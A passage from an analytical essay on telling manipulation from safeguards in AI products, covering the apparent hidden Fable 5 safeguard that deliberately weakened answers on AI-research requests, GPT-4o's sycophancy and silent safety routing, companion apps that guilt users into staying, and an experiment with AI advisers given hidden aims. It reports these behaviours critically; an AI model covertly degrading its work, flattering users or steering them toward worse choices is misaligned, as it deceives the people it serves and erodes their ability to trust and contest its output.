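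Safety groups do try to separate themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. He was good at addressing ordinary people, but the way he did it had become a liability for the Center.

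### Leicht's critique and the replies

In September 2025, months before these events, the policy writer Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned safety advocates against creating a popular movement. Leicht objected to funders and professional advocates cultivating public involvement as a strategy, but not to ordinary people getting involved.

Leicht argued that useful AI policy changes as the technology changes, while large movements find it hard to drop a demand once people have rallied behind it. A movement founded on pausing at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would already have been obsolete. Supporters also could not see whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expected more popular causes, such as jobs or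 hostility to technology companies, to take over a movement with such an abstract aim.

He also thought organisers could spoil the support they already had. He argued that when the US Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws, senators believed public opposition was genuine. If they later learned that safety funders had been building a movement, they might dismiss real opposition too.

Leicht's last concern was guilt by association. Most people don't know the field well, so a visible protest would shape their idea of AI safety more than years of research would. Moderate groups can benefit from the presence of radical ones, but only if the public can tell them apart. He doubted that the public could do this when both got money from the same donors.

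Events have supported some of this. Humans First became a campaign against data centres within months, and opponents used its origins against it. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and quotes Leicht's point that environmental and labour groups have larger lobbies and constituencies. But November's ballot results suggest that doubts about one organisation did not discredit public opposition more broadly, at least to data centres.

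McCoy replied that Congress will act on AI regardless, that the organised groups that show up will shape the result, and that safety advocates' concerns will be left out if they stay away. Transformer adds that existential risk already ranks last among the public's concerns, so the field has little to lose by joining a coalition. This argument addresses the worry about capture better than the worry about reputation, because a field with little popular support may still have credibility with officials. Leicht considered that credibility one of the field's two main assets.

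Supporters of a coalition also say that its causes share a root, since lost jobs and lost control of AI both involve people losing power over their lives. In a reply published by Transformer, a reader rejected this because losing control means an AI acts against its overseers, which has nothing to do with unemployment. The two problems would need separate laws, such as compensation for workers who lose their jobs and testing rules to stop dangerous models.

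*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes a more patient approach, in which advocates go to town halls, unions and churches and talk to people as equals. But another reader told Transformer that these advocacy organisations make ordinary people feel crazy or ostracised if they join without accepting "the doom thinking".

Leicht instead proposed a set of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a specific stake in AI. He gave the example of Encode, which had combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Artists could organise over copyright and unions over work. Each group would have a clear demand, and its mistakes would be less likely to damage safety researchers because the public would not see the group as part of their field. But none of these groups would have a particular reason to campaign about humans losing control of AI.

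## How to tell manipulation from a safeguard

A group that campaigns against exploitative chatbots has to decide which hidden product changes to oppose. If it opposes all of them, it will sometimes attack real safeguards, but excusing anything a company calls protection will give companies a reason to use the word more freely. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation precisely enough to settle such cases, and regulators have begun to write rules. These definitions and rules lead to different conclusions about the hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

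### Does manipulation have to be secret?

The widely cited paper *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuading someone means offering reasons they can weigh, and coercing them means leaving them no acceptable alternative. Manipulating them means influencing their decision in a way they don't notice and so cannot allow for. The paper's examples include advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers, algorithms that nudge workers, and the use of psychological profiles in elections.

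*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence on people's decisions that exploits their "decision-making vulnerabilities". Loneliness, tiredness and a wish for praise could be such vulnerabilities. The victim may lose money, but the article argues that the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make decisions that are really their own.

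The June safeguard fits only part of this definition. It was secret, but it did not exploit a weakness in anyone's judgement. A researcher who received weakened training code could reason well and still go wrong, because the code looked like Claude's best effort. The difference may not matter to that researcher, but "deception about quality" describes this more accurately than "manipulation".

Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be secret. A guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is going on. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk defends an "indifference view", on which manipulators choose a means of influence because it is effective and not because it shows the target a good reason. One example is a person who shares fake news to signal group membership, without caring whether the story is true. Klenk used to call this "carelessness" but found that the word suggested laziness,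 when many manipulators plan carefully.

The indifference view applies well to AI companies, because a company can train a chatbot to win approval without anyone planning to deceive. But it may be too broad. Suppose a company picks the most frightening wording for a safety warning because it stops people from clicking, whether or not it informs them. On this view the warning looks manipulative, even if it prevents harm.

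Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation damages autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. Anyone who says that a manipulative product reduces autonomy therefore needs evidence that it does.

### Four tests

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about a change to an AI product.

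*Does the company disclose it where the user will see it?* Disclosing it somewhere else is not enough. Anthropic disclosed the June safeguard only in the system card. Banks, which handle a similar problem better, keep their fraud-detection rules secret but tell customers when they have blocked a payment.

*Whose interest does it serve?* People who exploit a weakness usually do so for their own gain. But a safeguard often disadvantages the user to protect other people, as when a filter stops someone from designing a virus. A disadvantage to the user is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. A large gain for the company is more suspicious, especially if nobody outside the company can confirm that the change protects anyone.

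One test is whether the user can contest the restriction. Users must notice a restriction before they can complain about it, rephrase the request or switch to a competitor.

*Would users accept it if the company told them?* A speed limiter on a hired van works just as well when the driver knows about it, but flattery loses much of its effect once the listener learns that the speaker praises everyone. A would-be attacker will never accept the filter that stops the attack, so it is fairer to ask what users would accept before they knew whether the change would affect them.

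People's immediate reactions are a poor guide to that last answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. A company that judged replies only by whether users liked them would therefore conclude that it should flatter users.

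### A flattering chatbot and an app that won't say goodbye

OpenAI made roughly this mistake with GPT-4o. It released a flattering version on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A small group of users had seemed to like the new version in tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched it anyway.

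Nothing in that account suggests that OpenAI wanted the model to flatter people, so a definition of manipulation that requires intent would clear the company. The indifference view would not, because a model trained on approval learns to produce whatever earns a thumbs-up, whether or not it offers good reasons.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, give a clearer example of manipulative design. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular apps replied to 1,200 farewells. In five of them, including Replika and Character.ai, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user talking. Some made the user feel guilty about leaving so soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and others carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which is meant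 to support wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a companion app evidently doesn't need them to function.

The researchers then ran four experiments with about 3,300 American adults in total. Participants who tried to leave a chat got either a plain goodbye or one of the tactics, and the tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase is large partly because people who get a plain goodbye have little reason to write again. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement better than enjoyment did. The tactics also carried a risk for the company, since they made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it, especially when the wording was needy or coercive.

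The user can see every word of these farewells, which seems to conflict with the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues could reply that the purpose is hidden, because the user sees a sad friend and not a tactic for lengthening sessions. But some participants evidently recognized the tactic and were annoyed by it, and it still kept people in the chat.

| | Disclosed where the user will see it? | Whose interest? | Can the user contest it? | Would users accept it if told? |
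|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flattering GPT-4o** | No | Mainly OpenAI's, if praise brings users back | Yes, once they notice, and complaints helped to end it | Probably not, though many enjoyed it |
| **Companion app that discourages leaving** | The message is visible but its purpose is not | The app company's | Partly, since the user can leave but has to resist pressure to stay | Probably not, given the reaction in the experiments |
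| **Visible biology block in Fable 5** | Yes, with a notice | The public's, and Anthropic's reputation | Yes, by complaining or using another model | Probably its aim, but not how much it blocked at launch |
| **Hidden safeguard in Fable 5** | Only in the system card | The public's, according to Anthropic, but it also hindered competitors | No, because the user could not tell when it acted | The researchers who spoke out did not |

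On most of these tests, the hidden safeguard resembles the companion app more than the biology block. Its best defence is that it served the public, but that is the claim outsiders are least able to check.

The last column does point to a difference, however. Anthropic later pursued the aim of the June safeguard openly, although the safeguard's original method would not have worked if it had been honestly announced. A companion app could not be open about its aim, because a message that read "I am saying this to lengthen your session" would lose much of its power.

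One fairly principled test for telling a safeguard from manipulation is whether its aim still makes sense after the company has told users about it. A protective aim should pass, and a company that can pursue it openly has little excuse for secrecy. The test is also more practical than judging motives, because outsiders can ask a company to announce a change and watch whether it still works. It will not settle every case, because a company might honestly believe that a visible safeguard would be too easy to evade, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

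### The FTC's three steps

American law addresses the problem through its rules against deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, three weeks after Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguard, the FTC released a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft sets out how the agency would apply Section 5 to companies that market AI.

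A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has used this test since 1984, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The draft applies it to AI in three steps.

The FTC begins with what consumers expect. It quotes Anthropic's marketing of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It infers from such promises, and from the products' purpose, that people expect an AI system to aim for the best output that the company's technology and resources allow. It also cites a figure, from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

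A company may deceive consumers through undisclosed steering, which means designing a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective", a phrase the law firm ZwillGen quotes in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026). Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) explains that the FTC would treat such steering the same way whether the company did it for profit, to shape public opinion or to obey a state law. Hallucinations, the false statements a model makes because of its technical limits, generally do not count as steering.

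A company can pursue other objectives if it discloses them clearly enough to change what people expect. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the company cannot bury this information in its terms of service. PPC Land adds that the notice must be more prominent and persistent the further the product departs from what people would otherwise assume.

There are exceptions. Companies need not disclose limits they impose for cybersecurity, or refusals to produce material that the First Amendment does not protect.

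### A consumer rule with a political target

The draft's wording could apply to any hidden objective, but the FTC has openly focused on ideological ones. Its announcement quoted its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as wanting to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026). The draft's examples include a developer that trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts and one that pursues "so-called 'equity'".

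The draft also singles out Colorado's AI law, which can make AI companies liable when their customers' use of a product leads to discrimination. The FTC fears that companies will distort accurate answers to avoid that liability. It argues that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that it requires companies to deceive people. President Trump had ordered the FTC in December 2025 to address such laws.

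The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that no unaltered model exists for a company to go back to. A language model becomes useful only after developers have trained it to answer questions and to prefer some replies to others, and each step involves a choice. As an illustration, ZwillGen asked three leading chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but one chose Albert Einstein as the third and two chose Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong, so a regulator could not say which chatbot had moved away from the best answer.

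The argument is persuasive about opinions but weaker about the June safeguard. Anthropic had its own baseline, which was the answer Fable 5 would have given if the classifier had not flagged the request. Comparing that answer with the one the user received does not require a theory of objective truth.

The groups' main objection is constitutional. They ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, with a federal agency deciding whether an editor had put ideology ahead of accuracy and requiring a disclaimer if so. Keith Fentonmiller, a former FTC lawyer, recalls in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC refused in 2004 to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising. Its chairman at the time said the First Amendment left that judgement to the public. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Noble and Tsukayama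 also warn against making the government the arbiter of truth.

The groups think disclosure makes the problem worse, because a company would have to announce that it had put an ideology ahead of accuracy. They distinguish this from disclosing facts, such as the text of a system prompt. The distinction would help with hidden safeguards, because a company can state a fact about its product, such as "We weaken some answers about AI research," without admitting to an ideology.

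Other objections concern state law. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state's consumer protections, and that only Congress can override them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, also asks the FTC to withdraw the draft. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate. ZwillGen agrees, noting that early facial recognition systems worked well for white men and poorly for other people, and became more accurate when that bias was corrected.

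The most useful critique for judging safeguards is *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). Sayyed agrees that motive is irrelevant to deception and that fine print does not cure a misleading headline, but finds no evidence for the draft statement's claims about what consumers expect. People who rely on an answer may still assume that the company balanced accuracy against safety and the law. The draft also gives little support for its claim that companies train models to distort facts, citing only one news report about one employee's remarks.

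Sayyed also objects to the exceptions, arguing that an undisclosed safety refusal steers a user away from their goal in the same way as an answer that reflects an undisclosed commitment to equity. Either both need disclosure or neither does, unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. Aaron Rieke, another former FTC lawyer, made the point satirically in a letter reproduced in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*. Rieke asked the FTC for a quarterly "schedule of values" that would tell companies which values counted as ideology and which as common sense, and that future administrations could update by swapping the column headings.

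If an agency can decide which hidden objectives are prudent and which are ideological, a safeguard might be lawful under one president and deceptive under the next. A rule requiring disclosure of every hidden objective would protect safety teams better, though it would leave them less discretion.

The comment period closed on 31 July. On 19 August, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the statement as proposed, and the Federal Register still listed it that way at the end of the month. In a final version, the FTC would tell companies how it intends to use Section 5, but the statement would still not have the force of law, and courts could disagree with it.

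### Europe's test is harm

The European Union's AI Act asks mainly what a technique does to people. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright, and one of its bans concerns manipulation. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several further conditions hold:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
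- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban, which also has a significant-harm condition, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

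Article 5 draws on both sides of the philosophical debate. It covers subliminal techniques, which are hidden by definition, and manipulative techniques, which can be in plain sight. It can apply even if the company did not intend the harm. Disclosure can matter because it may leave people better informed, but it does not automatically make a technique lawful under Article 5.

### Which cases each rule would catch

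Neither rule has been tried on these four cases, so the answers below are readings of the text and not rulings.

| | FTC's draft | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering GPT-4o** | Doubtful, because OpenAI seems not to have intended the flattery | Possible if the flattery led someone into serious harm |
| **Companion app that discourages leaving** | Poor fit, because a guilt-inducing goodbye is not a less accurate answer | The best fit of the four, but only with significant harm |
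| **Visible biology block in Fable 5** | No, because users get a notice | No, because it leaves users able to make an informed choice |
| **Hidden safeguard in Fable 5** | Yes, on a plain reading | Probably not, because the harm was too small or too hard to show |

The FTC's draft closely fits the hidden safeguard. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to give worse answers to some requests, for a purpose the user had not chosen. The launch post created an expectation that the system card contradicted, and a detail deep in a technical report would be unlikely to correct that expectation. The exceptions would probably not apply, because research on training pipelines is not cybersecurity and helping with it is not clearly speech that the First Amendment leaves unprotected.

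Anthropic could answer that its customers were mostly specialists who read such reports, and that the safeguard affected too few requests to be material. The second argument is weak because the affected customers were paying for the work that the safeguard weakened. The FTC might not need the new theory. Sayyed notes that ordinary deception law already covers false express claims, and a promise to inform users whenever a safeguard intervenes is such a claim. It is unclear whether the agency would bring a case. The draft names no company as a target, and the hidden safeguard had little to do with the ideologies the draft criticizes.

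The draft doesn't settle how to treat flattery. ZwillGen asks whether a developer that trains a model not to flatter users has overridden what they want or made the model more accurate, and the FTC's theory allows either answer. A company that knowingly kept a flattering model because it was good for business would be easier to accuse, since it would be giving worse answers on purpose.

The theory mostly doesn't cover companion apps because it is about accuracy. But the FTC has other powers over them. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and in September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies with consumer chatbots to report on their safety practices and how they make money.

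Article 5 comes closer to covering the companion app because it applies to pressure that people can see. But a regulator would need evidence of significant harm, such as a vulnerable user who became isolated or spent far more than they could afford. A few extra minutes of chat would not be enough. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues measured engagement and irritation, which would help to show that behaviour had been distorted but would not establish significant harm.

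The same condition probably protects a hidden safeguard. A researcher might lose several days to weakened code, and a large company might lose a good deal of money, but someone would first have to prove that the safeguard was responsible. EU consumer law forbids misleading practices without requiring significant harm, but it protects people who buy for private purposes, and most of the affected researchers were using Fable 5 for work.

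Even where the FTC's draft applies, its remedy would solve only part of the problem. Suppose Anthropic had put a permanent banner on Fable 5 that read "This model gives deliberately weaker help with some AI research." The banner would be prominent and true, and it might well satisfy the FTC, but it would not tell researchers which answers to contest. For that, they would need a notice on each affected answer, as in the visible version.

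The alternatives favoured by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF have a similar gap. The groups suggest that the law could require companies to publish their system prompts, which 89% of participants in a study by Anna Neumann and colleagues supported to some degree. That would help expose a change like the one to Grok, but it would not reveal a steering vector or a small set of extra weights. The groups also suggest compulsory model cards, which are short documents that describe a model in a standard format. The system card for Fable 5 was already a much longer document of this kind.

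## Whether users object to the restriction or to the concealment

Disclosure rules will do most to prevent backlash if people are angry about secrecy. If they mainly resent getting a different answer from the one they wanted, a notice will only alert them that this has happened. The June safeguard is a poor test because Anthropic introduced the restriction and the secrecy together, and customers had the visible version for at most a couple of days. OpenAI's long dispute with GPT-4o users is a better test because OpenAI openly removed the model twice and, between those removals, began switching people away from it without a notice.

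### The switch away from GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

GPT-5 also came with a router, meant to improve speed and quality, that chose a faster or a more thorough model for each request. Fortune (2025) reported that many users disliked the loss of control and that some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. OpenAI soon began using the router for safety as well.

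OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user showed signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which spends longer on a problem before answering. The switch would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI had disclosed this, the most contentious part of the plan, more than three weeks before the row began.

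Users noticed the switching on 27 September. Lex, in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, traced rerouted messages to an undocumented model labelled gpt-5-chat-safety. According to The Decoder, Lex found that emotional or personal messages often went there even when harmless, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. A second model seemed to take over when a request might be illegal. These were one user's tests, though others reported similar results.

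OpenAI's Nick Turley replied within about a day. In the statement Willison quotes, Turley said OpenAI had already mentioned the system, but he described it as covering "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. Someone who had read the September post would have expected a switch during a crisis, but probably not after complaining about a bad day at work. Lex also pointed to a 16 September post in which Sam Altman promised to treat adult users like adults, which made the router look like a broken promise.

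Users complained about secrecy and lack of choice at the same time. One subscriber quoted by TechRadar objected to "silent overrides" and also argued that adults should be able to pick the model that suits their work. Users could not turn the routing off. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user reported that customer support had explained the safety routing. The explanation did not satisfy this user, who also suspected a bug and still wanted to opt out or lock a chat to GPT-4o.

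OpenAI changed which model received the rerouted messages but not how it notified users. In its release notes for 3 October, OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 Instant could now handle signs of distress as well as the slower reasoning model could, so ChatGPT would send such messages to that model instead. Users would still have to ask which model was active, and those who didn't suspect a switch would have no reason to ask.

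OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) makes the company's fullest case for the policy. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to serious mental health conversations. By their ratings, the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI had picked difficult conversations, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, this is reasonable evidence that the switch could help someone in trouble. The answers would be just as good if ChatGPT told users about the switch, so this evidence doesn't justify making it silently.

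A footnote in the same post concedes that the system must tolerate some false positives if it is to catch enough real cases. The numbers are worse than "some" suggests. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained a sign of suicidal thoughts or plans, which is 500 in a million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It flags 450 messages correctly and 9,995 incorrectly, so the share of flags that are right is

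450 / (450 + 9,995) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4%. A system that also reacts to emotional topics in general will flag many more people who are in no danger. A notice on every switch would have shown each of them the mistake. Some would have complained, and a few might have been hurt by the suggestion that a machine thought they were unwell. That last possibility is a better reason for discretion than Anthropic had in June, since nobody is hurt to learn that a classifier has mistaken them for an AI developer.

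OpenAI ended the dispute over routing GPT-4o by withdrawing the model. On 29 January 2026, it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It explained why, acknowledged that some people would be frustrated, and promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its other models. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers, so the share was presumably higher among people who could choose it.

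TechRadar reported renewed anger despite the openness. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and found the most around the day of the retirement. A restriction can therefore cause a large protest without any secrecy. This doesn't show that people mind restrictions more than secrecy, because permanent removal is a bigger loss than an occasional switch.

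### What the protesters asked for

Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the protesters wanted back, to sort them by theme, reason and demand. About 27,600 posts made a specific demand, and each could make up to three.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | Would disclosure meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountability, including disclosing and explaining major changes** | 46% | Partly |
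| **Restoring or keeping GPT-4o** | 42% | No |
| **An end to routing and other interference with the model's behaviour** | 21% | No |
| **Control over which model to use** | 20% | No |
| **An end to insulting portrayals of GPT-4o's users** | 13% | No |
| **A fair transition, including reasonable notice** | 12% | Partly |

Accountability was the most common demand, at 46% of the posts with a demand, which supports the view that openness matters. But this category also includes posts that wanted OpenAI to respond to complaints or accept responsibility for its decisions, so not all of them were necessarily asking for disclosure. Another demand, for a fair transition, appeared in 12% of the posts. The two categories cover at most 58% of the posts, if none made both demands, so at least 42% asked for nothing that a clearer announcement could have provided.

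People's reasons for objecting to the router varied with what they demanded. Among posts that demanded an end to interference with the model, 39% said the alternatives were not equivalent, 30% mentioned the style or quality of the replies, and only 15% appealed to users' rights or the fairness of the decision. These users seem to have been complaining mostly about what they got after the switch. Among posts that demanded accountability, 38% appealed to rights.

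These figures call for some caution. Wu had not yet tested how reliably the model sorted demands, and early checks on the reasons found only moderate agreement about which combination of reasons a post contained. The hashtag also favours people who wanted GPT-4o back, because subscribers who disliked only the secrecy and didn't care which model answered had no obvious reason to write "#keep4o". The posts came from 6,270 accounts, at about ten posts each, so the sample represents a committed movement more than it does ChatGPT's users.

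In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon made things worse by writing "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". Alignment is a central term in safety research, and roon used it to dismiss a model that people were grieving over. Roon later deleted the post. Nobody has measured whether it changed anyone's opinion of the safety field, but readers might understandably come to associate the field's vocabulary with contempt for users.

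The August protest gives some idea of why an open removal made people so angry. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, before the safety router existed. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an attachment to it. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls a child's plate away.

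Lai also tested whether a loss of choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned such a loss, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair process, compared with 14.9% of the others. They were not significantly more likely to mention friendship or grief. The difference in rights language came almost entirely from the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which also included rights language. Posts that described a loss of choice in milder terms were no more likely to include it than posts that barely mentioned the loss.

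The result is suggestive but fragile, because 31 posts are very few and the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Lai found both kinds of language by searching for set phrases, so the overlap may partly reflect people who use a lot of political vocabulary. Even so, the result suggests a grievance separate from both restriction and concealment. Users who feel that a company has taken a decision away from them may object even if the new model is good and the company has announced it.

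They may also feel that they have nowhere to go. Lai cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote that dissatisfied people can either leave or speak up. A programmer who dislikes one coding model can try another, but switching to another company's chatbot would not have brought back Rui. Wu's figures fit this explanation, because only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

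### Harm without complaint

People can resent an open restriction, but they can also fail to notice a hidden one that harms them. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 14 September 2026. An earlier version, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), describes the design in detail.

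The 233 participants each considered three invented situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a fight with a close friend). Each situation had four options, one clearly the best. In the financial situations, the other three were a product that did not exist, one that offered more than the buyer needed, and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser for at least ten turns.

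The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three advisers. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden aim, set by instructions that awarded it 100 points if the participant chose a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and nothing for the best. The third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that participants' odds of preferring a bad option were five to eight times as high with the advisers that had hidden aims as with the honest adviser. Preferences shifted toward the bad option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial situations and up to 20 in the emotional ones. The tactics did not reliably add to the effect.

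Most participants still called their adviser helpful. In the financial situations, 87% did so with the second adviser and 79% with the third, compared with 98% with the honest one. The pattern was similar in the emotional situations. The researchers did not ask whether the adviser had ulterior motives, but some participants raised the possibility themselves. In the financial situations, 13% did so after talking to the second adviser and 29% after the third, while nobody suspected the honest one. The tactics therefore seem to have made manipulation easier to notice without making it much more effective. In the emotional situations, no more than 10% of participants voiced suspicion about any one adviser, and the differences between advisers could easily have been chance.

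The participants had been harmed in that they now preferred worse options, but few of them knew of anything to complain about. This suggests that outrage depends more on discovering the harm than on the harm itself. The Fable 5 case is nearly the reverse. Researchers were furious about the safeguard before any of them had identified an answer it had weakened, because Anthropic had told them it existed.

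The comparison has limits. The choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had participants' personality profiles, which most chatbots do not start with. Participants learned the truth at the end, but the main results concern their preferences and their ratings of the adviser, not how angry they were when they found out. Steering someone towards a bad purchase also differs from writing slower code, because code can fail a test, which leads its author to look for a reason.

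Some of the cases can be set side by side to separate what happened from what people knew.

| Case | What users lost | What they knew | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025** | A model many relied on | The model was gone | Protest, and OpenAI restored it |
| **Safety router, September 2025** | The chosen model, for some messages | A general announcement, but no notice on each message | Anger about both secrecy and choice |
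| **Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026** | The same model, permanently | The date and OpenAI's reasons, two weeks ahead | The highest number of #keep4o posts |
| **Hidden safeguard, June 2026** | Some quality on some AI research | That it existed, but not when it acted | Anger among AI researchers, and Anthropic made it visible |
| **Advisers with hidden aims** | Sound advice | Nothing until the end | Most called the adviser helpful |

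Only the last group was mostly content, because it knew the least. A company that judges a hidden safeguard by the number of complaints will therefore think it is doing well until someone discovers the safeguard.

### When people know they are being steered

Companies sometimes suggest that a safeguard has to be secret to work. Research on nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, gives some reason to doubt this. The best-known nudge is the default, the option people get if they do nothing. Critics have argued that defaults work only on people who are unaware of them.

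*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with advance directives, which record what treatment people would want if they became too ill to say. Participants completed a hypothetical directive with one goal already selected. For some, the default favoured relieving pain, even if that meant a shorter life, and they had to enter their initials to change it. The researchers told some people about the defaults before they chose and others afterwards, with a chance to revise. Hagmann's slides for a 2014 talk of the same name show that the researchers explicitly told participants that the study was about defaults, that there were two groups, and which answers would already be checked for each.

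The default still influenced people's choices in both cases. In a summary of the work for Carnegie Mellon University, Rea noted that critics had expected people to resist the default once they knew about it, or even to deliberately reject it. If a disclosed default keeps its influence, a company gains little by hiding it.

The experiment does not apply directly to the Fable 5 safeguard. The people filling in the directives had no reason to resist the default, and the researchers had nothing to gain from either answer. Someone who thinks a default serves the company that set it may well argue with it or reject it out of spite. An attacker trying to get round a filter will also use whatever a notice reveals. The experiment is most relevant to safeguards for ordinary users who do not want to defeat them, and the ChatGPT router was mainly a safeguard of that kind.

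A more recent study found that disclosure can fail to protect people from biased AI suggestions. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' own opinions moved towards it. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the experiments involved more than 2,500 people, and that neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards prevented the shift. The results appeared in *Science Advances* (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

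Telling people about a feature and seeing whether it still works does not reliably distinguish a safeguard from a trick. The advance directives still worked after disclosure, but so did the biased writing tool. A company could put a truthful warning on a manipulative feature, keep most of the effect, and cite the warning as proof of good faith. The important question is whether people who understand the feature would agree to it, which is harder to observe than whether it still influences them.

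Both experiments also measured what people chose or believed. Neither can show whether a warning makes people less angry, because a person can follow a default and still resent whoever set it.

### How much anger a notice removes
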